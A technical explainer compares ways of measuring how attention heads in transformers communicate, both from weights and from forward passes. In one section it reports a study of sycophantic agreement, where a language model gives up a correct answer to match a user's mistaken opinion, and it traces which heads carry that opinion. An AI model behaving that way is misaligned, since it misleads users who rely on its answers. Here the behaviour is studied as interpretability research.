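The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Dividing by the two norms prevents a pair from scoring highly just because its weights are large. The score is 0 if the later head can't read anything the earlier head writes, and it can't exceed 1.

The Frobenius norm also measures the typical length of a matrix's output when its inputs are spread evenly across all directions. Real activations are larger in some directions than others, so two heads with a high score may still pass little between them when the model runs. The score also leaves out anything that travels from one head to the other through an MLP layer.

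### What would two unrelated heads score?

To find the chance level, split each matrix into its singular components. Component $j$ of the earlier head writes to a direction $u_j$ with strength $\sigma_j$, and component $i$ of the later head reads from a direction $v'_i$ with strength $\sigma'_i$. The squared score is then a weighted average of squared dot products:

$$CS^2 = \sum_i \sum_j p'_i\, p_j\, (v'_i \cdot u_j)^2, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2},$$

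with $p'_i$ defined in the same way for the later head. If the heads are randomly oriented, each squared dot product averages $1/d$, where $d$ is the width of the stream. This is because the $d$ squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1 and none is favoured. The weights also add up to 1, so the average of $CS^2$ is $1/d$ and a typical score is about $1/\sqrt{d}$. That is 0.036 at a width of 768 and 0.016 at a width of 4,096.

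This chance level doesn't depend on the size of the heads or on their singular values, but the highest possible score does. If both heads have 64 equal singular values and the later head reads from exactly the directions the earlier head writes to, their score is only $\sqrt{1/64}$, or 0.125. Two heads with one component each would score 1 if those components lined up. A score of 0.12 might therefore come from a nearly complete overlap or from a single strong shared direction.

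Singular values also affect how much scores vary by chance. When each head has 64 equal singular values, nearly all random pairs score very close to 0.036. If one component dominates each head, about one random pair in 20 scores more than twice the chance level.

### Measuring overlap without strength

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) uses a measure that ignores the strength of each direction. In GPT-2 small, each head's output matrix can write to 64 independent directions, which together form a 64-dimensional subspace of the stream. Its query, key and value matrices each read from a subspace of the same size. To compare two subspaces, choose 64 perpendicular unit vectors that span each of them and put them in the columns of $U$ and $U'$. The Projection Kernel is

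$$PK = \lVert U^\top U' \rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2 \theta_i .$$

The $\theta_i$ are called principal angles. The first is the angle between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace. The second is the angle between the closest pair perpendicular to those, and so on. The kernel is 64 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. If they share a few directions exactly and are otherwise perpendicular, it equals the number of shared directions. For random subspaces, it is the sum of the squares of 64 × 64 dot products. Each square averages 1/768, so the kernel averages 64 × 64 / 768 ≈ 5.3.

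A small example shows how the two measures differ. In a stream with four dimensions, an earlier head writes to dimension 1 with strength 3 and to dimension 2 with strength 1. Two later heads each read equally from two dimensions, head A from 1 and 3 and head B from 2 and 3. Both share one dimension with the earlier head, so the Projection Kernel is 1 for both. The composition score is $3/\sqrt{20}$, or 0.67, for head A and 0.22 for head B.

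It isn't obvious which measure is better. The composition score gives more weight to a head's strongest directions, which is appropriate if they carry its most important signals. But if a direction's strength has little to do with its importance, a few strong directions hide the rest.

### How the two measures compare

Yamagiwa and colleagues first tried both measures on key composition in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. The Projection Kernel was large for only two pairs, each consisting of a previous-token head and the strongest induction head. The induction mechanism requires these connections. The composition score was large for only one of those pairs and relatively high for many other pairs.

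Across all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head in GPT-2 small, the two measures gave similar rankings, with rank correlations of 0.89 for query composition, 0.84 for key composition and 0.87 for value composition. But researchers usually look only at the highest-scoring pairs. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations were −0.25 for query, −0.11 for key and 0.19 for value composition.

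Part of this fall comes from how the pairs were chosen. A pair can enter the group with a high value on only one measure, which lowers the correlation and can make it negative. Still, someone who investigates only the top pairs will study substantially different connections depending on which measure they use.

Yamagiwa and colleagues then checked which measure's top pairs contained more heads with known roles. They labelled 36 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, most of which earlier researchers had linked to the John-and-Mary task, and calculated the area under the precision–recall curve. The area would be 1 for a perfect ranking and roughly 0.25 for a random one, since a quarter of the heads were labelled. The Projection Kernel averaged 0.40 over the three types of composition, while the composition score averaged 0.27, barely better than chance. The kernel also averaged higher in two other small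 models, BLOOM-560M (0.27 vs. 0.14) and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct (0.25 vs. 0.19).

This is reasonable evidence for the kernel, but the labels come mainly from one task, so a high score between two unlabelled heads counts as an error even if those heads work together on something else. For value composition in GPT-2 small, two general-purpose similarity measures did better than the kernel. The kernel also missed some previously reported connections, such as those from duplicate-token heads to the keys of an inhibition head.

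A high kernel value can also be hard to interpret. Head 4.7 of GPT-2 small (layer 4, head 7, counting from zero) reads from directions that many earlier heads write to and writes to directions that many later heads read from. Yamagiwa and colleagues guessed that it relays information at each position. They ran the model and found that, in this head, each position does attend mostly to itself. But the residual stream already carries information forward at each position, so they couldn't say what the head adds.

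Comparing kernel values with the chance level doesn't help much either. The chance level is 5.3, and their formula for random subspaces gives a standard deviation of only 0.11. When they compared queries with queries, keys with keys and so on, using simplified weights, the average over all pairs of heads was 7.71. That is about 22 standard deviations above chance, so nearly any pair could look significant. Heads in a trained model share directions for many reasons, so comparing a pair with other pairs in the same model is more informative.

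### Splitting heads into components

Merullo and colleagues had also found the composition score unhelpful in GPT-2 small, where pairs of heads known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. They suspected that heads communicate through only one or two of a head's 64 directions, and that the other directions obscure this signal in a score for the whole head.

They therefore wrote each matrix as a sum of its singular components,

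$$W = \sum_{i=0}^{63} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top ,$$

and calculated a separate composition score for each. A single component reads from one direction and writes to one direction. In inhibition head 8.6, component 2 scored five standard deviations above the head's average component when paired with mover head 9.9. The largest of 64 values from a normal distribution would typically be about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, so this is unlikely to be just the result of picking the highest. The other inhibition heads also had one dominant component, and duplicate-token head 3.0 had two components that stood out.

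The method found no such component in the connection between a previous-token head and an induction head. A likely reason is that the two connections carry different amounts of information. An inhibition head only needs to signal which of two names to suppress, and a single direction is enough for that. A previous-token head must pass on which of 50,000 tokens came before, which probably takes many directions. The Projection Kernel, which counts shared directions, did give high values to connections from previous-token heads to induction heads. The two methods may suit different kinds of signal.

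Merullo and colleagues then tried to recover the known circuit for the John-and-Mary task from the weights alone. They scored component 6 of inhibition head 7.9 against other heads to find those that might write to it or read from it. Most of the heads in the circuit stood out more clearly than with whole-head scores.

This is impressive for a method that never runs the model, but it relied on earlier experiments. The researchers started from a component they already knew to be important and judged by eye whether the right heads stood out. Without the earlier experiments, they would have had a list of strong connections and no way to tell what the heads did.

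### Do the components matter when the model runs?

To test whether the scores reflect communication between heads, Merullo and colleagues removed individual components from the inhibition heads by setting their singular values to zero. They then measured how much more the mover head attended to the correct name than to the repeated one. Removing the highest-scoring component of one head generally reduced this difference by 7–14%, although removing it from head 7.3 had little effect.

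In another test, the researchers kept only one component in each inhibition head. The average difference in attention fell from 0.7 to 0.3 when they kept the component with the highest composition score, and to 0.04 when they kept the one with the largest singular value. The strongest direction in a head is therefore not necessarily the one that matters for a given task, which supports the objection to weighting directions by their strength.

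Another experiment replaced a head's entire output with a vector along a single component's direction. Scaling the vector up or down could make the mover head avoid either the first or the second name. Components with other roles and randomly chosen heads didn't have this effect. Since the replacement vector came from the weights, it contained nothing about the actual names, so the signal must represent their order.

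Interventions on a few directions can be misleading, because they may activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. To address this, Merullo and colleagues took the components they had found in the weights and swapped the signals along them between pairs of nearly identical prompts. The swap removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the correct name, but made it choose the other name only 35% of the time. A direction that earlier researchers had optimised for this purpose removed 111.5% of the preference and made the model choose the other name 45.1% of the time, so the components did nearly as well without any optimisation.

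Merullo and colleagues could not always tell from the weights what a strong connection was for. Component 0 of head 8.3 also scored highly with mover head 9.9, but removing it changed the difference in attention on the name task by less than 0.01. Head 8.3 seems to attend to plausible continuations, for example from "eating" to "pork" but not from "drinking" to "pork". When they added its signal to the stream, the mover head's attention to such words rose slightly on average, but inconsistently.

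### A subspace shared by many heads

A pairwise score doesn't show whether each pair of heads has its own channel or many heads share one. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (Song, Xu and Zhong, 2024) examines this question for the heads that copy repeated sequences.

They first trained a transformer with two attention layers, one head in each and no MLP layers, to continue repeated segments. They then tested it on longer segments with a different distribution of tokens. Around training step 2,000, its error on the new sequences fell sharply. At the same time, the product $W'_{QK} W_{OV}$ of the two heads developed large values on its diagonal, as one would expect if the later head matches a token with a copy of itself. The main directions the earlier head wrote to also became aligned with the main directions the later head read from.

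They measured this alignment by the highest cosine similarity between any direction in one 10-dimensional subspace and any direction in the other. The Projection Kernel instead sums over all the principal angles. Choosing the best match raises the chance level. At a width of 768, two random 10-dimensional subspaces would typically score about 0.2, compared with 0.036 for two random directions.

In pretrained models, Song and colleagues selected the heads that attended most strongly to the previous token or to the token an induction head should copy. They then kept those with strong diagonals in their products, which left an average of nine previous-token heads and seven induction heads per model. Shuffling the QK matrices among the induction heads lowered the probability of correct copying only slightly. Replacing those matrices with QK matrices from random heads outside the group lowered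 it much more. They got similar results with the OV matrices of the previous-token heads.

The heads in each group are therefore roughly interchangeable, which would be surprising if each pair used a private channel. A random QK matrix is a weak comparison because it probably comes from a head that does something unrelated, so it would damage copying whether or not the original heads shared a channel. Comparing shuffled with unshuffled heads is more informative. Selecting heads by their diagonals also favours those that already fit together.

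For a more direct test, Song and colleagues combined the induction heads' QK matrices and extracted the directions those heads used most (50 in GPT-2). They then edited a quarter of the model's heads. Copying accuracy fell slightly when the edited heads could use only those 50 directions to calculate attention, and heavily when they could use everything except them. The 50 directions make up about 6.5% of the dimensions in GPT-2's stream, so the information needed for copying is concentrated in a small part of it. To show that copying in particular depends on this subspace, one would also want to measure the damage from removing 50 other heavily used directions.

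### Different weights for the same model

Two models can have different weights and still always produce the same output. If a measurement differs between them, it partly reflects the choice of weights used to represent the model.

One way to change a head's weights without changing what the head computes is to pick any invertible 64 × 64 matrix $A$ and replace $W_K$ with $A W_K$ and $W_Q$ with $(A^{-1})^\top W_Q$. The two changes cancel in $W_{QK}$. Similarly, we can replace $W_V$ with $A W_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_O A^{-1}$. The composition score stays the same because it uses only the products, and the Projection Kernel stays the same because each matrix still spans the same subspace. Yamagiwa and colleagues also include a simpler baseline score that multiplies $W'_Q$ by $W_O$ directly, and this score can change.

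Folding LayerNorm's learned weights (its gains) into the next query, key and value matrices is another such rewriting, and it can change both measures. Suppose a head's query weights are (1, 1) in two dimensions of the stream, and an earlier head writes in the direction (1, −1). These directions are perpendicular, so the heads seem unconnected. If the gains are 2 and 0.5, folding them in changes the query weights to (2, 0.5), and the cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.51. The folded weights describe the connection better because they include a step that the signal passes through.

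Because LayerNorm subtracts the mean, adding the same number to every entry of the stream doesn't change what a head reads. A researcher can therefore centre a head's output matrix by removing the part that writes equally to all dimensions. Centring can also change both measures. For instance, if the reading weights already map that part to zero, removing it from the output matrix reduces the denominator of the composition score but not the numerator.

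The last rewriting rotates the whole residual stream. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the entries and doesn't subtract the mean. A rotation leaves the root mean square unchanged, so once we have folded in the gains, we can rotate everything components write to the stream and adjust everything that reads from it to match. With LayerNorm, the rotation must also leave the direction of the mean fixed. The rotation doesn't change either of our measures, because they depend only on how the heads' directions lie relative to each other. It does change measures that depend on individual coordinates, such as the directionality score that some researchers use to compare training objectives.

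| Rewriting | When it preserves the model's output | Composition score | Projection Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invertible change inside a QK or OV pair | Always, without rotary positions | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Folding gains into the next matrices | Normalisation comes just before the head reads | Can change | Can change |
| Centring output matrices | LayerNorm | Can change | Can change |
| Rotating the residual stream | RMSNorm with gains folded in, or LayerNorm if the mean direction stays fixed | Unchanged | Unchanged |
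| Any invertible change to the stream | No normalisation at all | Can change | Can change |

Scores for singular components behave like the composition score in the table, because they use the same QK and OV matrices.

### Rotary positions and shared keys

Rotary position encoding rotates pairs of query and key entries by an angle that grows with position. A head's QK matrix then depends on the distance between tokens, so no single matrix product describes its attention. Merullo and colleagues say this is why their method can't cleanly calculate query and key scores for such models. Value scores are unaffected because rotary encoding doesn't change the OV matrix. In Pythia-160m, which uses rotary encoding, they located an inhibition head by running the model, then used the weights to find an induction head that feeds its values.

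They suggest comparing the output matrix with the query or key matrix separately. If that comparison uses norms, its result can vary between query and key weights that give the same attention scores. Rotary encoding restricts which weights are equivalent in this way, but we can still double both rows of $W_Q$ that form a rotated pair and halve the corresponding rows of $W_K$ without changing the scores. The Projection Kernel avoids the problem because it depends only on the subspaces the matrices span, and Yamagiwa and colleagues could apply it to Qwen2, which uses rotary positions.

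The product can still be useful without the rotation. Song and colleagues' formula ignored the rotary positions in their small model, but the diagonal still emerged as the model learned to copy. Some pairs of entries rotate very slowly, so the product can remain a fair approximation over short distances. It is safer to compute the score at several distances and check whether the result persists.

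Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads have separate queries but share keys and values. Heads in a group get identical Projection Kernel values for key and value composition, because the kernel uses only the shared matrix. Yamagiwa and colleagues left Qwen2 out of their search for heads with many connections because of these ties. The composition score usually still differs within a group, since it also involves each head's own query or output matrix, but that difference doesn't mean the heads read different things through their shared keys.

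### Putting two checkpoints into the same form

Yamagiwa and colleagues calculated the Projection Kernel and the composition score for GPT-2 small before and after folding and centring, which did not change the model's output. For each measure, they listed the 20 highest-scoring pairs of heads for each type of composition. After the changes, 57 of the 60 pairs stayed on the lists with the Projection Kernel, but only 16 did with the composition score (11 for value composition, 4 for key composition and 1 for query composition).

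Folding can change the kernel, as the example with two gains shows. The kernel was robust to folding in this model, but other models may have more uneven gains. The earlier comparison of the two measures took the composition score's top pairs in GPT-2 small from the original weights, so some of the score's poor performance may be due to the form of those weights. A fairer test would compare the measures after folding.

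Someone could make this mistake without noticing. TransformerLens, a widely used library for interpretability research, used to fold gains and centre weights by default when loading a model. Version 3.0, released in April 2026, added a loading method that keeps the original weights unless the user asks for these changes, and version 4.0 removed the old method in September. Two researchers could therefore load the same checkpoint, use the same formula and get different lists of connected heads.

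A researcher should put two checkpoints into the same form before comparing their scores. For models that normalise the stream just before each layer reads from it, this means folding in the gains and, if the model uses LayerNorm, centring the output matrices. The original BERT instead normalises the stream after each layer adds to it, so its gains act on everything earlier heads have written and must be included in the product between the two heads.

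Models of different widths also have different chance levels, so raw scores aren't comparable even in the same form. A composition score of 0.05 is 1.4 times the chance level at a width of 768 but 3.2 times at 4,096. Measuring the overlap between heads in two models also makes no sense if the models were trained from different random weights. Their residual streams may be arranged differently, so a low overlap wouldn't show that the heads do different things.

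## What does running the model on chosen inputs add?

Each head attends to the same places under two sets of weights that represent the same model, even if the two sets give different composition scores. A researcher can also run two separately trained models on the same text and compare their attention weights directly, regardless of how their residual streams are arranged. The results reflect everything that happens in a real run, including what earlier layers have added to the stream, but they describe only the inputs the researcher chose.

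### The prefix-matching score

The standard measurement of this kind is Olsson and colleagues' prefix-matching score, which uses random tokens written twice in a row. With $N$ tokens in each copy, an induction head at position $i$ in the second copy should attend to position $i-N+1$, so its average attention to the correct token is

$$PM = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=N+1}^{2N} A_{i,\,i-N+1} .$$

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, use this version, normally with 50 tokens. To see how it works with four, suppose a head has these attention weights on the sequence A B C D A B C D:

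| Position | Current token | Should attend to | Attention there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A | B at position 2 | 0.6 |
| 6 | B | C at position 3 | 0.8 |
| 7 | C | D at position 4 | 0.7 |
| 8 | D | A at position 5 | 0.1 |

The score is 2.2/4, or 0.55. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the last position, which would raise this head's score to 0.70. With 50 tokens, leaving it out changes a score by at most 0.02.

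A head that attends equally to every token so far would score 0.16 on this sequence but 0.014 on 50 tokens written twice, so scores from sequences of different lengths aren't comparable. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) uses short sequences of 8 to 20 tokens and puts the noise floor early in training at about 0.1.

A head can also get a perfect score without matching any tokens. In the example, a head that always attends three positions back would hit every target. Chen, Luo and Pan choose the length of each sequence at random, which would expose such a head because the correct distance keeps changing. The formula is also written for heads that can't attend to later positions, so it needs adapting for masked models.

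### What random tokens control for and what they cost

In ordinary text, a head may attend to the right token for the wrong reason. Bajaj and colleagues give the example of a list that contains "blue" and "sky". A model may predict "sky" after "blue" because the words go together, even if they were far apart in the list. With random tokens, neither word associations nor word frequency helps the model predict the next token. Researchers often exclude unusual tokens too. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the most frequent 4% and the least frequent 4% of the vocabulary.

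The drawback is that models rarely see such sequences in training, so their heads may behave differently on them than on normal text. Training data does contain some similar text, though. Chen, Luo and Pan found XML files full of long encoded strings, and one text that just repeats "Aczg", among the training samples that most promoted induction heads.

Pouw and colleagues checked whether random sequences give similar results to real prompts. They studied SpiritLM, a version of Llama-2-7B that Meta researchers trained further on a mixture of text and speech. Whenever a token in a real prompt had occurred before, they recorded each head's attention to the token after the earlier occurrence and, as a baseline, its attention to a random earlier token. The resulting scores were distributed across heads similarly to those from random sequences. This result is reassuring but comes from one model,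 and the two methods could produce similar distributions and still disagree about individual heads.

They also compared random text tokens, random speech tokens (each covering 25 milliseconds of audio) and a mixture of the two. The same kinds of heads scored highly on all three, but their scores varied. On real prompts, only 25 of the top 50 heads for text were also in the top 50 for speech. Some of the others may specialise in one type of token, but a head that ranks 49th on one list and 51st on the other also counts as unique to the first, so the lists may exaggerate specialisation.

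Entire sequences also rarely repeat. Bajaj and colleagues gave models 500 common words in random order, then repeated one word from the middle of the list. On average over 5,000 orderings, Qwen2.5-7B clearly favoured the word that had followed the repeated word in the list. Llama-3.1-8B barely did, although they report a higher average induction score for Llama (0.34 vs. 0.26). One repeated word is weak evidence that the whole list is starting again, and some models may start copying only after more of the list has repeated.

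### Does the head copy what it attends to?

Two heads could both put 0.9 of their attention on B at the second A, with one raising B's logit and the other lowering it. They would have the same prefix-matching score, but only the first would be an induction head.

The output copying score measures this difference. A researcher takes the head's output $h_i$ at a position in the second copy and multiplies it by $u_t$, the unembedding vector of the token $t$ that should come next. The result, $u_t \cdot h_i$, is the head's direct contribution to that token's logit. These raw numbers are hard to compare because some heads have larger outputs than others, and because the final LayerNorm divides by a different amount at each position. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, avoid both problems by comparing the contribution with the head's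 contributions to 512 random tokens that aren't in the sequence:

$$z = \frac{u_t \cdot h_i - \text{mean of the 512 contributions}}{\text{standard deviation of the 512 contributions}} .$$

If a head contributes 1.2 to the logit of B, and its contributions to the 512 other tokens average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.25, then $z$ is 4. Doubling the head's output would leave $z$ unchanged.

Aoyama and colleagues instead compare the correct token with the other tokens in the test sequence, which can give a different result. A head that attends equally to every token in the sequence and copies them all would slightly raise all their logits. It would score above zero when the correct token is compared with tokens outside the sequence, but it wouldn't favour the correct token over the others.

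Despite its name, the output copying score depends on where the head attends as well as on its OV matrix. The table shows what four idealised heads would score on repeated random tokens.

| Head | Prefix matching | Output copying, against outside tokens | Eigenvalue copying score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the correct token and copies it | High | High | High |
| Finds the correct token and lowers its logit | High | Negative | Negative |
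| Attends one token back and copies that token | Low | Near zero | High |
| Attends equally to everything and copies it | Low | Somewhat above zero | High |

Aoyama and colleagues found that prefix matching and output copying were highly correlated, so they mostly report only prefix matching. In a model with 125 million parameters, the best head's scores on both measures rose abruptly at about the same point in training, and the model's accuracy at predicting the second copy rose slightly later. This suggests that attention alone is enough to tell when induction heads form, but it doesn't show that attention alone is enough to classify every head in a finished model.

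Chen, Luo and Pan provide some evidence that it helps to measure what a head writes. They looked for the training samples that make induction heads form, using gradients to estimate how giving each sample more weight in training would change a score for one head. One version of the score was the head's contribution to the correct token's logit, which involves all four of the head's weight matrices. Another was prefix matching, which involves only the query and key matrices.

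They then retrained models with extra copies of the top samples. Samples chosen with the whole-head score promoted induction heads more than samples chosen with the attention-only score, and more than control samples with the same repeated two- and three-token phrases. This is evidence about choosing training data, so it doesn't show how often prefix matching mislabels a head. In another test, Chen, Luo and Pan removed an induction head from a small model at different points in training. The damage to copying grew with the head's prefix-matching score, so the simpler score seems to track this head's contribution to copying well.

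### Requiring high scores on both measures

Sycophantic agreement occurs when a model gives up a correct answer to match a user's mistaken opinion. Chen, Ying and colleagues used patching to find ten heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that carry the user's opinion to the end of the prompt. An alternative explanation is that these are ordinary induction heads. If the user says "I believe the answer is (B)" and the model's reply begins with the same words, an induction head would copy the "B".

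To test this, they calculated both scores for all 1,024 heads in the model, using 30 sequences of 50 random tokens written twice. They classified a head as an induction head if it exceeded the 95th percentile on both scores. Seven heads did, and none were among the ten opinion heads.

About 51 of the 1,024 heads must exceed each threshold, whatever the model has learned. If the two scores were independent, about 2.6 heads (1,024 × 0.05 × 0.05) would exceed both, and seven or more would do so only about 1% of the time. So the scores seem to be related in this model, but that doesn't mean all seven heads are induction heads. A model of the same size with random weights would typically have two or three heads above both thresholds if its scores were independent, so percentile thresholds are unsuitable for counting the induction heads in different models.

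All ten opinion heads scored close to zero on copying, but the score only measures direct effects on the logits. Chen, Ying and colleagues argue that these heads write a signal that later heads turn into an answer. If so, they would probably score close to zero even if they copied something for later layers to use, and the low scores are weak evidence that they aren't induction heads.

A different experiment provides better evidence. The user described an answer without using any of its words, such as calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars". Eight of the ten most important early heads were the same as when the user named the answer, which would be hard to explain if they only copied tokens.

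### Heads that retrieve without copying

A head can also raise the logit of the correct answer without attending to the answer. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) describes a long text in which one passage connects a character called Yuki with the Eiffel Tower. The answer to a question about the passage is "Yuki", but a useful head might attend to "Eiffel Tower". The usual test for retrieval heads would miss that head, because it only counts heads whose most-attended token is the token the model produces.

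Their method, Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS), multiplies attention by what the head writes. If $y$ is the correct answer token, the head's contribution from position $j$ is

$$\phi_{ij} = A_{ij}\; u_y^\top W_{OV}\, x_j .$$

In the paper's illustration, head A puts 0.30 of its attention on "Eiffel Tower" but writes nothing in the direction of "Yuki", so its contribution is about 0. Head B puts only 0.08 of its attention there but contributes 1.3. A score based only on attention would rank head A above head B.

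Some heads push the answer's logit up from everywhere in the text, perhaps because the answer is a common token. To exclude them, LOCOS adds up the contributions from the relevant passage and subtracts what a typical stretch of the same length contributes elsewhere:

$$S = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{passage}} \phi_{ij} \;-\; \frac{n}{T-n} \sum_{j \,\notin\, \text{passage}} \phi_{ij} .$$

Here $n$ is the length of the passage and $T$ is the number of positions the head can attend to. Suppose a passage of 10 tokens contributes 1.5 and the other 1,000 tokens contribute 20 in total. Ten of those other tokens contribute 0.2 on average, so the score is $1.5 - 0.2 = 1.3$. Gema and colleagues average this score over prompts that the model answers correctly.

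The LOCOS paper tested its method on six models using NoLiMa, a benchmark whose questions share few or no words with the relevant passage. Heads were disabled by replacing each head's query with its average query, so the head still produced output but its attention no longer depended on the question. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the top 50 LOCOS heads reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to 0.000. Disabling the top 50 heads from the usual test reduced it to 0.292, and disabling random heads had little effect. Disabling the LOCOS heads also had little effect on the model's arithmetic and its recall of facts from training.

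Only part of this improvement comes from measuring what heads write. Gema and colleagues also tried a version that makes the same comparison between the passage and the rest of the text using only attention. Disabling its top 50 heads left Qwen3-8B at 0.148, so the comparison accounted for about half of the improvement over the usual test. LOCOS also did better than this version in Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-12B, and the two were similar in two other models. The attention-only version did better in Gemma-3-27B, where disabling its top 20 heads left a score of 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS.

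The result could be circular, because LOCOS picks heads that raise the correct answer's logit, so disabling them should lower it. Gema and colleagues respond that disabling the heads with the most negative LOCOS scores did almost no harm, although these heads also have large effects on the answer's logit. But a head can get a negative score by lowering the answer's logit when it attends to the passage, and disabling such a head shouldn't be expected to hurt. A more convincing test would disable heads that raise the answer's logit just as much by attending to other parts of the text. It is somewhat reassuring that disabling the heads LOCOS picks also damaged performance on other benchmarks. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, fell from 0.55 to 0.08.

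LOCOS also measures only a head's direct effect on the logits, so it may undervalue heads that act through later layers. When Gema and colleagues ranked heads by patching instead, only two of the top ten in Qwen3-8B were also in the LOCOS top ten. They therefore treat the LOCOS heads as important collectively, not necessarily individually.

### What the weights leave out

A token-to-token matrix would not reveal head B's role. The link between "Eiffel Tower" and "Yuki" exists only in that text, and earlier layers have to add it to the residual stream before the head can use it. A forward pass captures the link because it computes the vectors the head reads. It also shows how much LayerNorm divides by at each position, which the weights alone don't determine.

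Attention is harder still to predict from weights, because tokens compete in the softmax. If the QK matrix gives a matching token a score 5 higher than every other token, the match gets 94% of the attention in a text of 10 tokens but about 1.5% in a text of 10,000, although the weights and the score are the same. Chen, Luo and Pan's formula for how training changes a head reflects this competition, because it depends on how the target's key differs from the attention-weighted average of all the keys.

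The first token in the text often wins this competition. Many heads put most of their attention on it when no other token matches well. If the first token's score in the 10-token example were 8 above the scores of the other nonmatching tokens, the match would get only 5% of the attention instead of 94%. In later layers, the first token's score usually depends on what earlier layers have added at that position, so it can't be calculated from the head's own weights alone. Attention to the first token may have almost no effect on the output if the value vector there is small, which is another reason to multiply attention by what the head writes. This competition may also help explain why Elhelo and Geva's weight-only scores matched heads' outputs less well when the heads could attend freely.

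### What the inputs never trigger

A low score on a forward pass may only mean that the inputs lacked what the head acts on. The 30 random sequences in the sycophancy study contained 1,500 tokens before repetition, or about 1% of Llama's vocabulary. A token-to-token matrix, by comparison, has a row for every token in the vocabulary. Random tokens also contain no opinions for an opinion head to carry, and no worked examples for function-vector heads, which pass on information about the task shown in a prompt.

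Even a small change to a realistic prompt can change which heads matter. Chen, Ying and colleagues compared prompts in which the user proposed a wrong answer with prompts in which the user only asked "Are you sure?". Only four of the ten most important early heads were the same in both cases. Several of the heads that mattered only for "Are you sure?" seemed to suppress the model's original answer, a role that researchers would have missed if they had tested only proposed answers.

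A head's weights can help a researcher choose other inputs to test. For instance, the Pythia head that maps "week" to "month" might seem inactive on random tokens, but a researcher who has examined its weights could also try prompts about lengths of time.

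## Do the highest-scoring heads do the work?

A head can score highly on copying or prefix matching even if the model would predict just as well without it. A model can also solve a task with heads that don't stand out on any measurement. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows how weak the link between a head's measurements and its role can be, using a task simple enough to analyse mathematically.

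### Solving a task with uninformative attention

The task is to predict the next bracket in a string of nested brackets. The valid strings form a Dyck language, which includes "[()]" but not "([)]". A model may only close the most recent bracket that is still open, so it has to track that bracket. It can do this by attending to the bracket, and earlier researchers had found heads that seemed to do so.

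Wen and colleagues analysed two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth of nesting. If such a model predicts perfectly on strings of any length, a matched pair such as "()" can't affect its later predictions, because a long enough run of matched pairs would otherwise outweigh the bracket that is still open. So the second layer's head must produce outputs for "(" and ")" that cancel out.

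For this to happen, the two value vectors must point in opposite directions, and the ratio of the two attention weights must make up for any difference in their lengths. The value vectors don't depend on which bracket is attending, so this ratio can't depend on it either. In terms of the QK matrix,

$$(e_q - e_{q'})^\top\, W_{QK}\,(e_{open} - e_{close}) = 0,$$

where $e_{open}$ and $e_{close}$ are the first layer's outputs for a matching pair, and $e_q$ and $e_{q'}$ are its outputs for any two closing brackets from which the head might attend. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition. They proved that perfect prediction requires it, as long as every bracket contributes something to the output. They also proved that a model that meets it can predict perfectly if its other weights are suitable.

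Even a head that attends equally to every position meets the condition, because all its scores are the same. Suppose the string so far is "([]", and the head writes a vector $a$ for "(", $b$ for "[" and $-b$ for "]". With equal attention, $b$ and $-b$ cancel and only a multiple of $a$ remains. The MLP that follows can use this to identify "(" as still open. Wen and colleagues also trained models with attention fixed as uniform, and these reached over 99% accuracy.

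A map of this head's attention would show nothing about how the model solves the task. But a researcher who also looked at the head's output would see that matching brackets produce opposite vectors, which is a strong clue. The example is therefore a better argument against studying attention alone than against studying it together with the output.

Wen and colleagues make a separate argument about weights, based on pruning, which means setting some individual weights to zero. They consider two small transformers that compute different functions, and a random transformer that is wider and four times as deep. With high probability, pruning can make the random model closely approximate either small one. The pruned model needs only half its layers for this, and the other half can pass their input along unchanged. These idle layers can be at any depth, so for any weight matrix, there are two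 pruned models that share that matrix but compute different functions.

This proves that a single matrix can't identify what the whole model does. It doesn't rule out narrower claims, such as that a head's OV matrix copies tokens. The proof is also about models that could exist, and pruned random networks may have little in common with trained ones.

### What the trained models learned

Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets. All the models reached at least 97% accuracy, but most did not attend to the last open bracket in the expected way. Across 40 sets of random initial weights, the average squared difference between two models' attention maps on the same string was 2.20, compared with 2.85 for completely random maps. When the researchers fixed the first layer so that it supplied only type and depth, the difference between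 trained models fell to 0.24, so the variation between solutions depends heavily on how much freedom training leaves.

Some models had tidy but misleading attention patterns. One single-layer model learned to reproduce its input bracket by bracket with over 90% accuracy, and its head seemed to attend only to closing brackets. That pattern doesn't explain the accuracy, because finding closing brackets wouldn't help the model reproduce an opening one. The residual stream already carries each bracket to the output, so the model doesn't need the head.

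The balance condition was more useful than the attention maps. Models that came closer to meeting it were more accurate on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times as long as those in training. A training penalty that encouraged balance improved this accuracy. The measure of balance combines attention scores with value vectors, so these results are further evidence for studying the two together.

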